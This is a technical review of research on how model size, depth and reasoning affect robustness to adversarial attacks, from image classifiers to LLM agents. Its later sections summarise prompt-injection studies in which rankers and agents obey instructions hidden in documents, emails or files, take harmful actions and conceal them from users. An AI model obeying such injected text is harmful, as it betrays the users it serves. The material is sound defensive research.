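
The best-known theorem in favour of large models is the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved for a broad class of models. It concerns the *Lipschitz constant* of a model, which is the smallest number $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le \mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

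A low constant means that the score can't change much when the input changes a little. If a screener's score has to move from $-1$ to $+1$ to change the decision, a constant of 20 means that the attacker must move the input by at least 0.1. Suppose that a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples with $d$ features each, and that the labels contain some random noise. If the model fits them so closely that it has matched part of the noise, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

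$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a model with 60,000 parameters, one per image, has a Lipschitz constant of at least 28. On a scale where a typical image has length 1, a change of 7 per cent of that length could then be enough to move the score from $-1$ to $+1$. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the minimum Lipschitz constant, so it falls to about 3 with 4.7 million parameters and to 1 with 47 million.

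The proof starts with a single smooth function. When inputs have many dimensions, isoperimetry implies that such a function takes nearly the same value at almost every input, so it can match random labels only by luck. The chance of matching one label is roughly $e^{-d/\mathrm{Lip}^2}$, and of matching all $n$, roughly $e^{-nd/\mathrm{Lip}^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to match all the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/\mathrm{Lip}^2$, and rearranging gives the law.

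The law assumes noisy labels, parameters of limited size and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, as points spread evenly over a sphere do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the isoperimetry assumption, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for other kinds of data, including sequences in which each example depends on the one before. *Four Extensions* also restates the original bound with explicit constants, including a division by 512 that lowers the minimum Lipschitz constant for the smallest MNIST model from 28 to about 0.05. The logarithmic factors lower it further. A minimum this low hardly constrains the model, so the law is more useful for showing how robustness scales than for predicting a particular network's Lipschitz constant.

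Bubeck and Sellke tried to apply the law to real data anyway, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so they replaced $d$ with an effective dimension. For ImageNet, which has 14 million images, they guessed a value a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixels and concluded that a robust model needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were then training for robustness had 100 million to 1 billion, which might explain why they weren't very robust. But Bubeck and Sellke also mention a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With that value, a robust model would need only 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. The law also doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model starts to fit the noise.

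### How extra layers and features could make things worse

A network's Lipschitz constant depends on how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. For deep networks, Bubeck and Sellke use the standard upper bound, which multiplies the layers' maximum stretches together, counting any value below 1 as 1. If every layer can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, the bound is 58 for ten layers and 3,325 for twenty. This bound gives some mathematical support to the worry that small disturbances grow from layer to layer in a deep network.

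The actual constant can be much lower, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretched. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. The product is 4, but together the two layers leave distances unchanged. If no layer stretches anything, the bound stays at 1 however deep the network is. The *lower* bound falls as depth increases, because the law of robustness becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$ for $D$ layers. Bubeck and Sellke warn against reading this as advice to build deeper networks, since the effect of depth nearly disappears if the product of the stretches is limited. The true constant lies between the two bounds, and neither bound determines whether a deeper network is easier to attack.

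An example from Fawzi and colleagues shows more directly how a complicated decision rule can make manipulation easier. They compare a classifier that divides the space of hidden factors with a single flat boundary to a classifier that divides it like a checkerboard, with alternating cells of side 1. With 100 factors, about 4 per cent of points lie within 0.05 of the flat boundary, while at least 99.4 per cent of points on the checkerboard lie that close to a cell of the other colour. Only a model with a lot of capacity could represent the checkerboard rule, although nothing in the example suggests that training would produce it.

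Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, asked a different question about complexity: how much ordinary accuracy a model loses when its developer trains it to be robust. They call the extra error on unaltered data the model's *sensitivity*, so a high value means that robust training adds a lot of error, not that attacks succeed. An adversarial influence function measures how fast the best parameters move as the size of the changes an attacker can make rises from zero. When those changes are small, the function gives a good approximation of the sensitivity without any adversarial training.

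In one of their cases, an outcome depends on $M$ features and a linear model uses $m$ of them. If each feature and the noise have variance 1, the sensitivity is roughly proportional to

$$m\,(M-m+1)$$

With $M=100$, the formula gives 910 for ten features, 2,550 for fifty, 990 for ninety and 100 for all hundred, so the cost of robustness first rises and then falls. In Deng and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can change an input by a fixed fraction of its typical length. Inputs with more features are longer, so the attacker's budget, and with it the first factor, grows as features are added. The second factor measures the variation that the model leaves unexplained, which shrinks as features are added. If the attacker's budget were fixed in absolute terms, the cost of robustness would fall with every added feature.

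They cite earlier experiments in which the penalty for robustness also rose and then fell as *capacity* increased, but their own theorem on capacity doesn't reproduce that curve. It compares linear models with quadratic ones, which also include squares and products of features. The linear model has higher sensitivity when the true relationship is strongly curved relative to the noise, but the quadratic model can have higher sensitivity when the curvature is weak. More capacity can therefore lower or raise the penalty for robustness, depending on the data.

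### What the theorems cover

Of the four kinds of complexity that a decision pipeline can have, these results cover only input features and model capacity.

| Result | What increases | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Input features | The attacker gains leverage, if the weights don't shrink |
| Suggala and colleagues, blank pixels | Input features | Smaller changes are enough |
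| Fawzi and colleagues | Hidden factors in the data | The best possible robustness falls |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Dimensions of the input | The best possible robustness falls, if the data are spread out |
| Nakkiran | Capacity | Robustness can become possible |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Capacity | A smoother fit can become possible |
| Product of layer stretches | Capacity, as depth | The worst case can grow |
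| Deng and colleagues | Input features | The cost of robustness rises, then falls |

The table has no row for Ilyas and colleagues because they don't vary any of these quantities. The hidden factors in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem belong to the task, so an engineer can't remove them by choosing a smaller model. None of the theorems covers a second model that checks the first, or a screener that starts reading applicants' websites.

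The law of robustness gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it does not guarantee that large models are safe. A trained model's constant can be far above the bound. A network with a hundred times the parameters could be ten times smoother, but it could also compute the same function as the small one, with the extra weights set to zero. To show that about $nd$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit, Bubeck and Sellke build a function with a low bump at each training example. This function matches every training label but outputs zero for almost any new input, so it is smooth but useless as a classifier.

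The Lipschitz constant also measures only the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average slope and still have a large Lipschitz constant. Even if someone computed the exact constant of a trained network, they couldn't tell from it how many real inputs lie near a steep part, or how often attacks would succeed.

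## Experiments on classifiers of different sizes

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how often attacks succeeded against different-sized versions of Inception v3, a widely used image network, trained on ImageNet. They multiplied the number of filters, the small pattern detectors in each convolutional layer, by factors between 0.5 and 2. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the parameters, because each filter also has twice as many inputs. At each width they trained one network normally and another with *adversarial training*, replacing half of the images in each batch with attacked versions that kept their correct labels.

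Wider networks were also more accurate on ordinary images, so the researchers divided accuracy under attack by accuracy without it. A ratio of 1 means the attack does not reduce accuracy. Without adversarial training, the ratio was highest at a middle width. The researchers suggested that the widest networks had begun to overfit. With adversarial training, the ratio kept rising with width and approached 1 at twice the normal width.

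That near-perfect ratio applies only to attacks that take a single gradient step. In a related test, the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A one-step attack left the standard-depth network with 27.2 per cent accuracy and a deeper version with 30.0 per cent. Adversarial training raised these figures to 74.5 and 75.6 per cent, a gain of about 46 points, while the extra depth added between one and three. But an attack that took many small steps cut the standard-depth network's accuracy to 3.0 per cent with adversarial training and 1.8 per cent without it. Against multi-step attacks, wider adversarially trained networks still tended to be more robust, but there were exceptions and no ratio came close to 1.

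Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, without success, and thought that much larger networks might be necessary. Other researchers later succeeded. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under small changes to every pixel rose from 44 per cent, achieved by Mądry and colleagues, to 71 per cent about six years later. The best networks were often very large, but extra computation improved robustness less than it improves ordinary accuracy.

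A larger network can also be the wrong use of that computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network with 79 million parameters that kept 71.59 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The previous record holder scored about one point lower, despite having 267 million parameters and using over three times as much computation. The researchers' scaling laws all implied that the older network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Scaling up further, they reached 73.71 per cent with 500 million training samples. That network was 93.68 per cent accurate on untouched images, so attacks still lowered its accuracy by 20 points.

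More data isn't enough either. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that, for networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, extra data eventually helps less if the network stays the same size. This fits the law of robustness, under which fitting more examples smoothly requires more parameters. With adversarial training, then, a larger network generally helps, but only if data and computation grow with it.

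### Depth and parameter count in ordinary networks

The pattern is less consistent without adversarial training. In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) ran black-box attacks on three families of ImageNet networks: ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, VGGs with 11 to 19 and DenseNets with 121 to 201. They used 1,000 photographs that every network classified correctly. For most of the attacks, they measured how much noise it took to change the label, on a scale where 0 means the altered image is identical to the original.

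Within each family, deeper networks generally took more noise and more time to attack. For one photograph of an airship, an attack called HopSkipJump needed 8.4 per cent noise against ResNet-18, 16.3 per cent against ResNet-50 and 28.6 per cent against ResNet-152. Another attack, limited to 1,000 queries, succeeded less often as the number of layers rose.

Comparing different designs gave another picture:

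| Network | Parameters (millions) | Average noise needed by HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet V2 | 2.3 | 0.015 |
| MobileNet V2 | 3.5 | 0.028 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| Xception | 22.9 | 0.083 |
| Inception V3 | 27.2 | 0.058 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 0.055 |
| VGG-19 | 143.7 | 0.024 |

The mid-sized networks were the hardest to fool, and VGG-19, with the most parameters, was easier to fool than all but the smallest. Juraev and colleagues conclude that depth makes a network more robust, while having more parameters tends to make it more vulnerable. But their data don't separate the two effects, because adding layers to a ResNet also adds parameters. The larger ResNets were harder to attack, so the apparent harm from parameters comes entirely from comparing networks that also differ in design. It also depends on the dataset. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, HopSkipJump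 needed the most noise against the smallest networks.

The amount of noise is also an imperfect measure of robustness. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack both shrink a large alteration step by step. The researchers stopped HopSkipJump after 20 rounds and the Boundary Attack after 1,000, which may have been too soon, so some of the remaining noise may reflect only the attack's slow progress. Slow progress protects a network from someone with few attempts, but a more patient attacker might find equally small changes for deep and shallow networks.

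In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) avoided the query problem by giving the attacker full access to each network. They used projected gradient descent and AutoAttack to test several sizes of ResNet, ShuffleNet and YOLO on ImageNet, and several sizes of five network families on the CIFAR datasets. Larger networks usually lost a smaller share of their accuracy under attack than smaller ones in the same family, though the difference was sometimes marginal and some families didn't follow the trend. There was little correlation between size and robustness across families.

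### Complexity without counting parameters

Khachaturov and Mullins looked for a better predictor in *effective dimensionality*, which estimates how many independent combinations of parameters the data have pinned down. It uses the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. If the curvatures in the different directions are $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ and $z$ is a fixed positive constant, the effective dimensionality is

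$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

A direction with curvature far above $z$ adds almost 1 to the total, and one with curvature far below $z$ adds almost nothing. For three directions with curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.1, the total is about 2 when $z=1$.

Measured by effective dimensionality, larger networks were mostly simpler than smaller ones in the same family, and simpler networks were generally more robust. Adversarial training also lowered effective dimensionality. After the researchers removed outliers, a drop of 10 in effective dimensionality among networks trained in different ways was associated with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in the share of accuracy that survived an attack. They tested only fairly small networks, and they warn that the correlation doesn't show that lower dimensionality causes robustness. If the pattern holds more widely, whether complexity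 helps the attacker could depend on how complexity is measured.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, changed the function that a network computes while barely changing its size. They took versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and trained them further on CIFAR-10. In two ResNet versions, they replaced the sharp bend in each unit's response with a smoother curve. In a third version, a vision transformer, they rescaled the signals between layers. Smoother settings made the networks less sensitive to fine detail, which the researchers treat as a sign of a simpler function.

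The simpler functions did worse against projected gradient descent. Accuracy under attack fell from 41.2 per cent at the most complex setting to 26.6 per cent at the simplest for ResNet-50, and from 32.5 to 17.3 per cent for the transformer. Accuracy showed no such trend under Pixle, an attack that uses the model's scores instead of gradients. ResNet-50 did best against Pixle at a slightly smoothed setting, with 17.8 per cent, and the transformer stayed between 90 and 93 per cent at every setting.

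Sensitivity to fine detail and effective dimensionality are different properties, so this need not contradict the finding that simpler networks are more robust. Oddly, a single-step gradient attack left the original ResNet-50 with 53.9 per cent accuracy, while the basic iterative method, which repeats small steps within the same limit, left it with 88.3 per cent. A well-tuned iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a single step, so at least one of the attacks was probably far from finding the worst inputs. The more complex functions may have been harder to search without being any safer, as with Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector.

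### Depth in an intrusion detector

Classifying photographs is a stand-in for the decisions that attackers care about. elShehaby and Matrawy tested a security decision directly by using the fast gradient sign method to attack five network intrusion detectors, which had one to five hidden layers. They scaled most of the 78 traffic features so that a change of 0.1 was a tenth of a standard deviation, and measured recall, the share of malicious flows that a detector catches. For comparison, they also attacked MNIST handwritten-digit classifiers with the same hidden layers.

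| Hidden layers | Recall, no attack | Recall, $\varepsilon=0.06$ | Recall, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Digit accuracy, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 97.8% | 53.3% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95.6% | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 95.4% | 32.5% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 59.2% | 0.0% | 45.1% |

The extra layers did not improve the detectors on ordinary traffic and made them much easier to evade. At the largest budget, the five-layer detector missed every malicious flow, yet its overall accuracy was 80 per cent because most of the test traffic was harmless. Depth had a smaller effect on the digit networks, and it helped up to four layers.

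elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the difference to the number of inputs. A digit has 784 pixels, so the attacker has plenty of leverage over even a shallow network. With only 78 features, they argue, a shallow detector resists well and each added layer makes it noticeably weaker. That is consistent with the theory for linear models, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't vary the number of features within either one.

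The layer sizes the researchers list show that the detectors grew from about 5,000 parameters to about 153,000, but not in step with their depth. Going from three layers to four multiplied the parameters by almost five, and recall rose slightly. The fifth layer added only about 6 per cent, and recall dropped to zero. If the result holds up, depth is a likelier cause than parameter count. But the researchers trained only one network of each depth, so chance differences in training might explain part of the pattern. They also used only a one-step attack, and they changed the feature values directly, which a real intruder can't do.

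*Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) shows that which network loses more accuracy can depend on the attack. On MNIST, a one-step attack lowered the accuracy of VGG11, a fairly deep network, by 4 points and that of LeNet, a much smaller one, by 11. Projected gradient descent lowered VGG11's accuracy by 15 points and LeNet's by only 1. On CIFAR-10, the one-step attack lowered the accuracy of a third network, MobileNetV2, by just 3 points, but that network had little accuracy to lose because it started at 18 per cent, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10.

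### A scaling law for altered images

The largest comparison of ordinary networks appears to favour size strongly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on ImageNet and fitted this relationship between the attack success rate, in per cent, and the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{attack success}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}N$$

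The formula gives a rate of about 42 per cent for 25 million parameters and about 21 per cent for 1 billion. Individual models can be far from the line. DINOv2-G, with 1.14 billion parameters, had a rate of 10.3 per cent, about half what the formula predicts. The line also reaches zero at around 35 billion parameters, so it can't hold for much larger models.

The attack success rate here is an average over six kinds of alteration:

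- random changes to colour, contrast or brightness
- two sets of geometric patterns laid over the picture
- objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds
- noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects

Zimmerli and colleagues call these black-box attacks, but none of them uses the model's outputs, or even a substitute model, to choose the alteration. The formula is therefore useful for describing how well models cope with unusual pictures, but it reveals little about how they would fare against an attacker who searches for their weak points. Sutton and colleagues' experiments showed that images that survive random changes can still have such weak points. A larger model could become much better at recognising blurred or partly covered objects and remain just as easy to fool with a gradient attack.

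Averages also hide what an attacker could achieve by picking the most effective alteration. One CLIP model had an average rate of 24.0 per cent, but a particular pattern of overlaid shapes fooled it on 79.0 per cent of the images it had originally classified correctly. Six volunteers still identified over 93 per cent of the objects behind that pattern, though they had only ten categories to choose from. Zimmerli and colleagues recommend testing next whether their trends hold under gradient-based attacks.

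### What else changes with size

Larger models are usually trained on more data, and across these 36 models the correlation between size and amount of data was 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues tried to separate their effects with a second formula, in which ten times as many parameters lowers the attack success rate by 12.5 points and ten times as much data lowers it by only 0.5 points. But the models also differed in design, training method and data quality, which the formula leaves out. A better comparison is within the DINOv2 family, whose four models range from 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters and all learned from the same 142 million images. The larger ones were more robust, but again only to alterations not tailored to them.

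Training can greatly change a network's robustness without changing its size. Zimmerli and colleagues further trained ResNet50, which has 25.6 million parameters, on images covered with geometric patterns. Two patterns with new shapes fooled the original network on 38.7 and 46.8 per cent of images, and the retrained versions on less than 16 per cent. The protection didn't extend to patterns in new colours. Comparing a retrained version with a larger network without that training would measure the effects of both training and size.

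The width experiment by Kurakin and colleagues controls for most of this, since it kept the data and the basic design fixed. Even there, the effect of size depended on whether they used ordinary or adversarial training. A fair test would also need several training runs at each size, to measure chance variation, and an attack tuned separately to each network. Without that tuning, a larger network might score better only because the attack suited the smaller one.

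## Experiments on language models and Go programs of rising capability

A fair test of size needs models that differ in little else and an attack tuned to each one. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) came close to that for text. It mainly used Pythia, a research family of language models that come in ten sizes and share a design and training data, and repeated some tests on the more modern Qwen2.5. The researchers trained each Pythia model to make simple decisions, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The attacker could add a short string to the end of the text, and the strongest attack used gradients to find a separate string for each input.

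Without an attack, the smallest Pythia model was 98 per cent accurate on spam and the largest was 99 per cent accurate. The researchers also counted only inputs that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary errors weren't mistaken for vulnerability to attack.

As with image classifiers, larger models within a family were often safer, but size alone did not guarantee it. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a third task, judging whether the first word of a text was longer than the second, size made no difference. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models did better on two tasks but not clearly on two others.

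The researchers also used adversarial training, in rounds that each added new attacks on the current model to the training data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that their total was higher.

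Larger models were also better at resisting an attack that differed slightly from the one used in training. When the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90 per cent of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. No model kept much protection when the string was at the very beginning.

### When both sides spend more

A defender can spend more on adversarial training, and an attacker can spend more on searching for a string. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation $A$ an attacker needs to succeed 2 per cent of the time after the defender has spent $D$ on training. On the spam task, the relationship for a model of a given size was roughly

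$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need to spend only 1.4 times as much to keep his success rate at 2 per cent when $D$ doubled. If he also doubled his spending, his success rate would rise. This happened at every size studied, so attackers had the advantage when both sides scaled up together.

But larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that continued, a big enough model might take more compute to attack than to defend. Howe and colleagues present this as an extrapolation, and it depends on their particular attack and on a fairly inefficient form of adversarial training. The comparison also covers only growth rates, and leaves out that a defender trains once while this attacker has to search again for every email.

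### Rankings that larger models get wrong

The strings in those experiments were mostly gibberish, and the classifiers had no instructions to follow. Prompt injection uses text that a language model can understand. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested it on models that rank documents by relevance to a search query, which is much like ranking résumés. They first recorded which document a model chose, then added text to one it had not chosen. The attack succeeded if the model then chose that document.

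They used two kinds of text. One commanded the model to choose the document, and the other told it to judge relevance by a different criterion that favoured the document. These are the success rates when the model compared two documents and the added text came at the end of one:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct command | Changed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 | 99.9% | 75.3% |
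| Qwen-3 | 1.7 | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-3 | 8 | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-3 | 14 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen-3 | 32 | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 1 | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 27 | 99.1% | 71.0% |

In Gemma-3, vulnerability rose fairly steadily with size, apart from a drop for the largest model in the last column. The pattern in Qwen-3 was irregular. Its smallest model was the easiest to hijack with a direct command, while the changed criterion hardly worked on the next two sizes but nearly always worked on the two largest. Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable, which agrees with the earlier study they set out to reproduce. In one of that study's search scenarios, however, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was less vulnerable than an 8-billion one.

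Some of the apparent robustness of small models is probably incompetence. When Yin and colleagues had the models rank a hundred search results with no attack, the smallest Gemma scored 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale of ranking quality, while simple keyword matching scored 0.51. A model that can barely compare documents may also fail to follow an instruction about comparing them. Nobody would deploy such a model as a ranker.

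The Flan-T5 family shows that a competent ranker doesn't have to be easy to hijack. Its 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.69 for ranking quality, slightly above the 0.67 of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, yet a direct command worked on it only 4.4 per cent of the time, compared with 61.2 per cent for Gemma. Flan-T5 has a different design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another writes the answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design helps, but they didn't test this. Flan-T5 was also trained differently, and it couldn't produce a valid answer when asked for a complete ordered list.

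In a severe test of whole rankings, they put the added text into every irrelevant document among the hundred candidates, and average quality fell from 0.66 to 0.29. They acknowledge that an attacker would seldom know which documents were irrelevant or be able to edit them all. Quality generally fell more for better rankers, but a ranker that starts at 0.72 also has further to fall than one that starts at 0.55. The pairwise success rates are therefore better evidence about the effect of model size, although they too exaggerate what one website owner could achieve against a real search engine.

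### A public competition

A fixed piece of text may happen to work better against some models than others, so Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, let people look for whatever worked. In their competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models acting as *agents*, meaning they could use tools, edit code or operate a computer screen. The attacker controlled one item that the agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

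Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers knew more than they usually would in practice, because they could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger.

Within Anthropic's Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models, with rates of 1.3 per cent for Haiku 4.5, 1.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Haiku had a separate reasoning phase before answering, while Sonnet and Opus, like most of the models tested, did not. If reasoning helps models resist attacks, the gap between Haiku and the other two would be larger under equal conditions.

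Across developers, a model's capability predicted little about how often attacks on it succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Attacks tended to succeed less often against higher-scoring models, but the correlation was only -0.31, and with so few models it could easily have arisen by chance ($p=0.3$). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent, yet attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to model family and training recipe. That is a reasonable reading, though the developers don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to test it.

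The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker defender, worked on Opus. A robust model therefore seems to block the easy attacks, leaving those that exploit a weakness most language models share. An attacker with the resources to practise on the strongest model gets attacks that work on many others.

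### INFUSE and the GPT-5 family

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as agents on longer tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up software by typing commands into a terminal. The attacker hid instructions in files, settings or program output that the agent would come across. A language model then judged from the record of the run whether the agent had been compromised, and a separate program looked for traces on the system, such as a changed password file.

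| Model | Compromised, by judge | Compromised, by traces | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |

GPT-5 was far more capable than Nano and was compromised about three times as often. GPT-5.4 completed the same share of tasks as GPT-5, but the judge found that it was compromised less than half as often. The traces show a smaller improvement. Neither measure is fully reliable. On a sample weighted towards disputed cases, the judge missed 24 of the 60 compromises that human annotators found, and the program sometimes flagged actions that an agent would have taken anyway.

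Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the benchmark, 3.2 per cent, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. Its runs kept hitting a spending limit and stopping early, and an agent that stops before it reaches the poisoned file can't be hijacked by it. By the program's count of traces, the rate was 11.4 per cent.

Among the open models, size was no better a predictor of vulnerability. In the Gemma-3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model was compromised less often (13.8 per cent) than the 12-billion one (18.7 per cent), though the two had been almost equally easy to hijack with a direct command in the ranking study. In the Qwen family, the rate rose from 10.4 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 25.7 per cent at 32 billion, but the 4-billion model also belonged to a newer generation. Across 16 models, the compromise rate was again only weakly correlated (-0.28)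 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

The rates also depend on the program that connects a model to the terminal. When Nguyen and colleagues took a sample of successful attacks and replayed them against agents running in two commercial coding tools, only 22 per cent still worked. The table compares the models under one set of conditions, and their ranking could also change with a different program.

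Dorzhiev (*RIPA*, 2026) found no consistent effect of model size in a simulated robot that read instructions from labels on objects. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Gemma model with about 4 billion obeyed all three injected labels every time. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters always resisted one label and always obeyed the other two. Dorzhiev tested each label 100 times per model, but the settings made the answers almost deterministic, so this was little more than three tests of each model. The models also came from different families, so size was not the only difference between them.

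Most of the commercial models in these tests are no longer their makers' best. By October 2026, OpenAI had moved from GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic had followed Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Google had announced Gemini 4. Newer models may well do better, since 45 per cent of the competition's replayed attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, GPT-5's result is a reason not to assume that they will.

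### Why following instructions better can cut both ways

A prompt injection succeeds only if the model accepts the injected instruction as part of its task and then carries it out. Greater capability can make the first step less likely and the second more likely. In a hypothetical case, a weak model accepts 80 per cent of injected instructions but can carry out only 30 per cent of those, so the attack succeeds 24 per cent of the time. A stronger model accepts only 40 per cent but can carry out 95 per cent of those, which raises the success rate to 38 per cent. If further training then cuts acceptance to 5 per cent, the success rate falls below 5 per cent. The attack's success rate rises and then falls, even though the model gets better at rejecting injected instructions at each stage.

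Something like this could explain the GPT-5 results. Nano often fails at ordinary tasks, so it probably fails at some of the attacker's too. GPT-5 often treated instructions in files as legitimate prerequisites for the user's task and carried out both. It finished the user's task in 94 per cent of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the result would usually have seen nothing wrong. GPT-5.4 was equally capable, which suggests that its lower rate comes from accepting fewer injected instructions.

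A model may fail to act on the difference between an instruction and data even when its internal activity reflects that difference. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, wrote pairs of prompts in which the same sentence was either a request to carry out or part of a note to summarise. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Given one example of each kind, it identified the request about 92 per cent of the time, even after the researchers had reversed how cues such as quotation marks were linked to the two kinds of prompt. A classifier that used only such surface features did no better than chance.

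In the smaller of these models, the distinction between a request and a quotation was already present in early layers, but altering it there never changed which tool the model chose. The same alteration in later layers changed the choice in 82 to 98 per cent of cases. Yu and colleagues edited the models' internal activity directly, so their experiment doesn't show what ordinary training would do. But the result makes it less likely that these models are hijacked simply because they can't tell a request from a quotation. Making a model larger might sharpen the distinction without making the model use it.

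Training against attacks seems to help larger models at least as much as smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, a pair of Llama models trained to resist prompt injection. The training cut the rate of compromise from 25.8 to 11.5 per cent at 8 billion parameters, and from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent at 70 billion. The larger model started out slightly worse and ended up slightly better, although the differences between the two sizes are within the margin of error. Howe and colleagues found a similar pattern with spam filters, where size was an unreliable defence by itself but became more useful once the developer trained against attacks.

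### More time to think

A developer can also make a model more capable without enlarging it, by letting it write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. This uses more *inference compute*, the computation spent on each decision. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, since replaced. Across a variety of attacks, more reasoning made the models more robust, and in many cases the attack success rate approached zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks or told them which kind to expect. They also found important exceptions, as well as attacks that target the reasoning itself.

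Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that making smaller open models reason for longer also made them more robust. The earlier work had assumed that the attacker can't see the reasoning. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues dropped that assumption and exposed the reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

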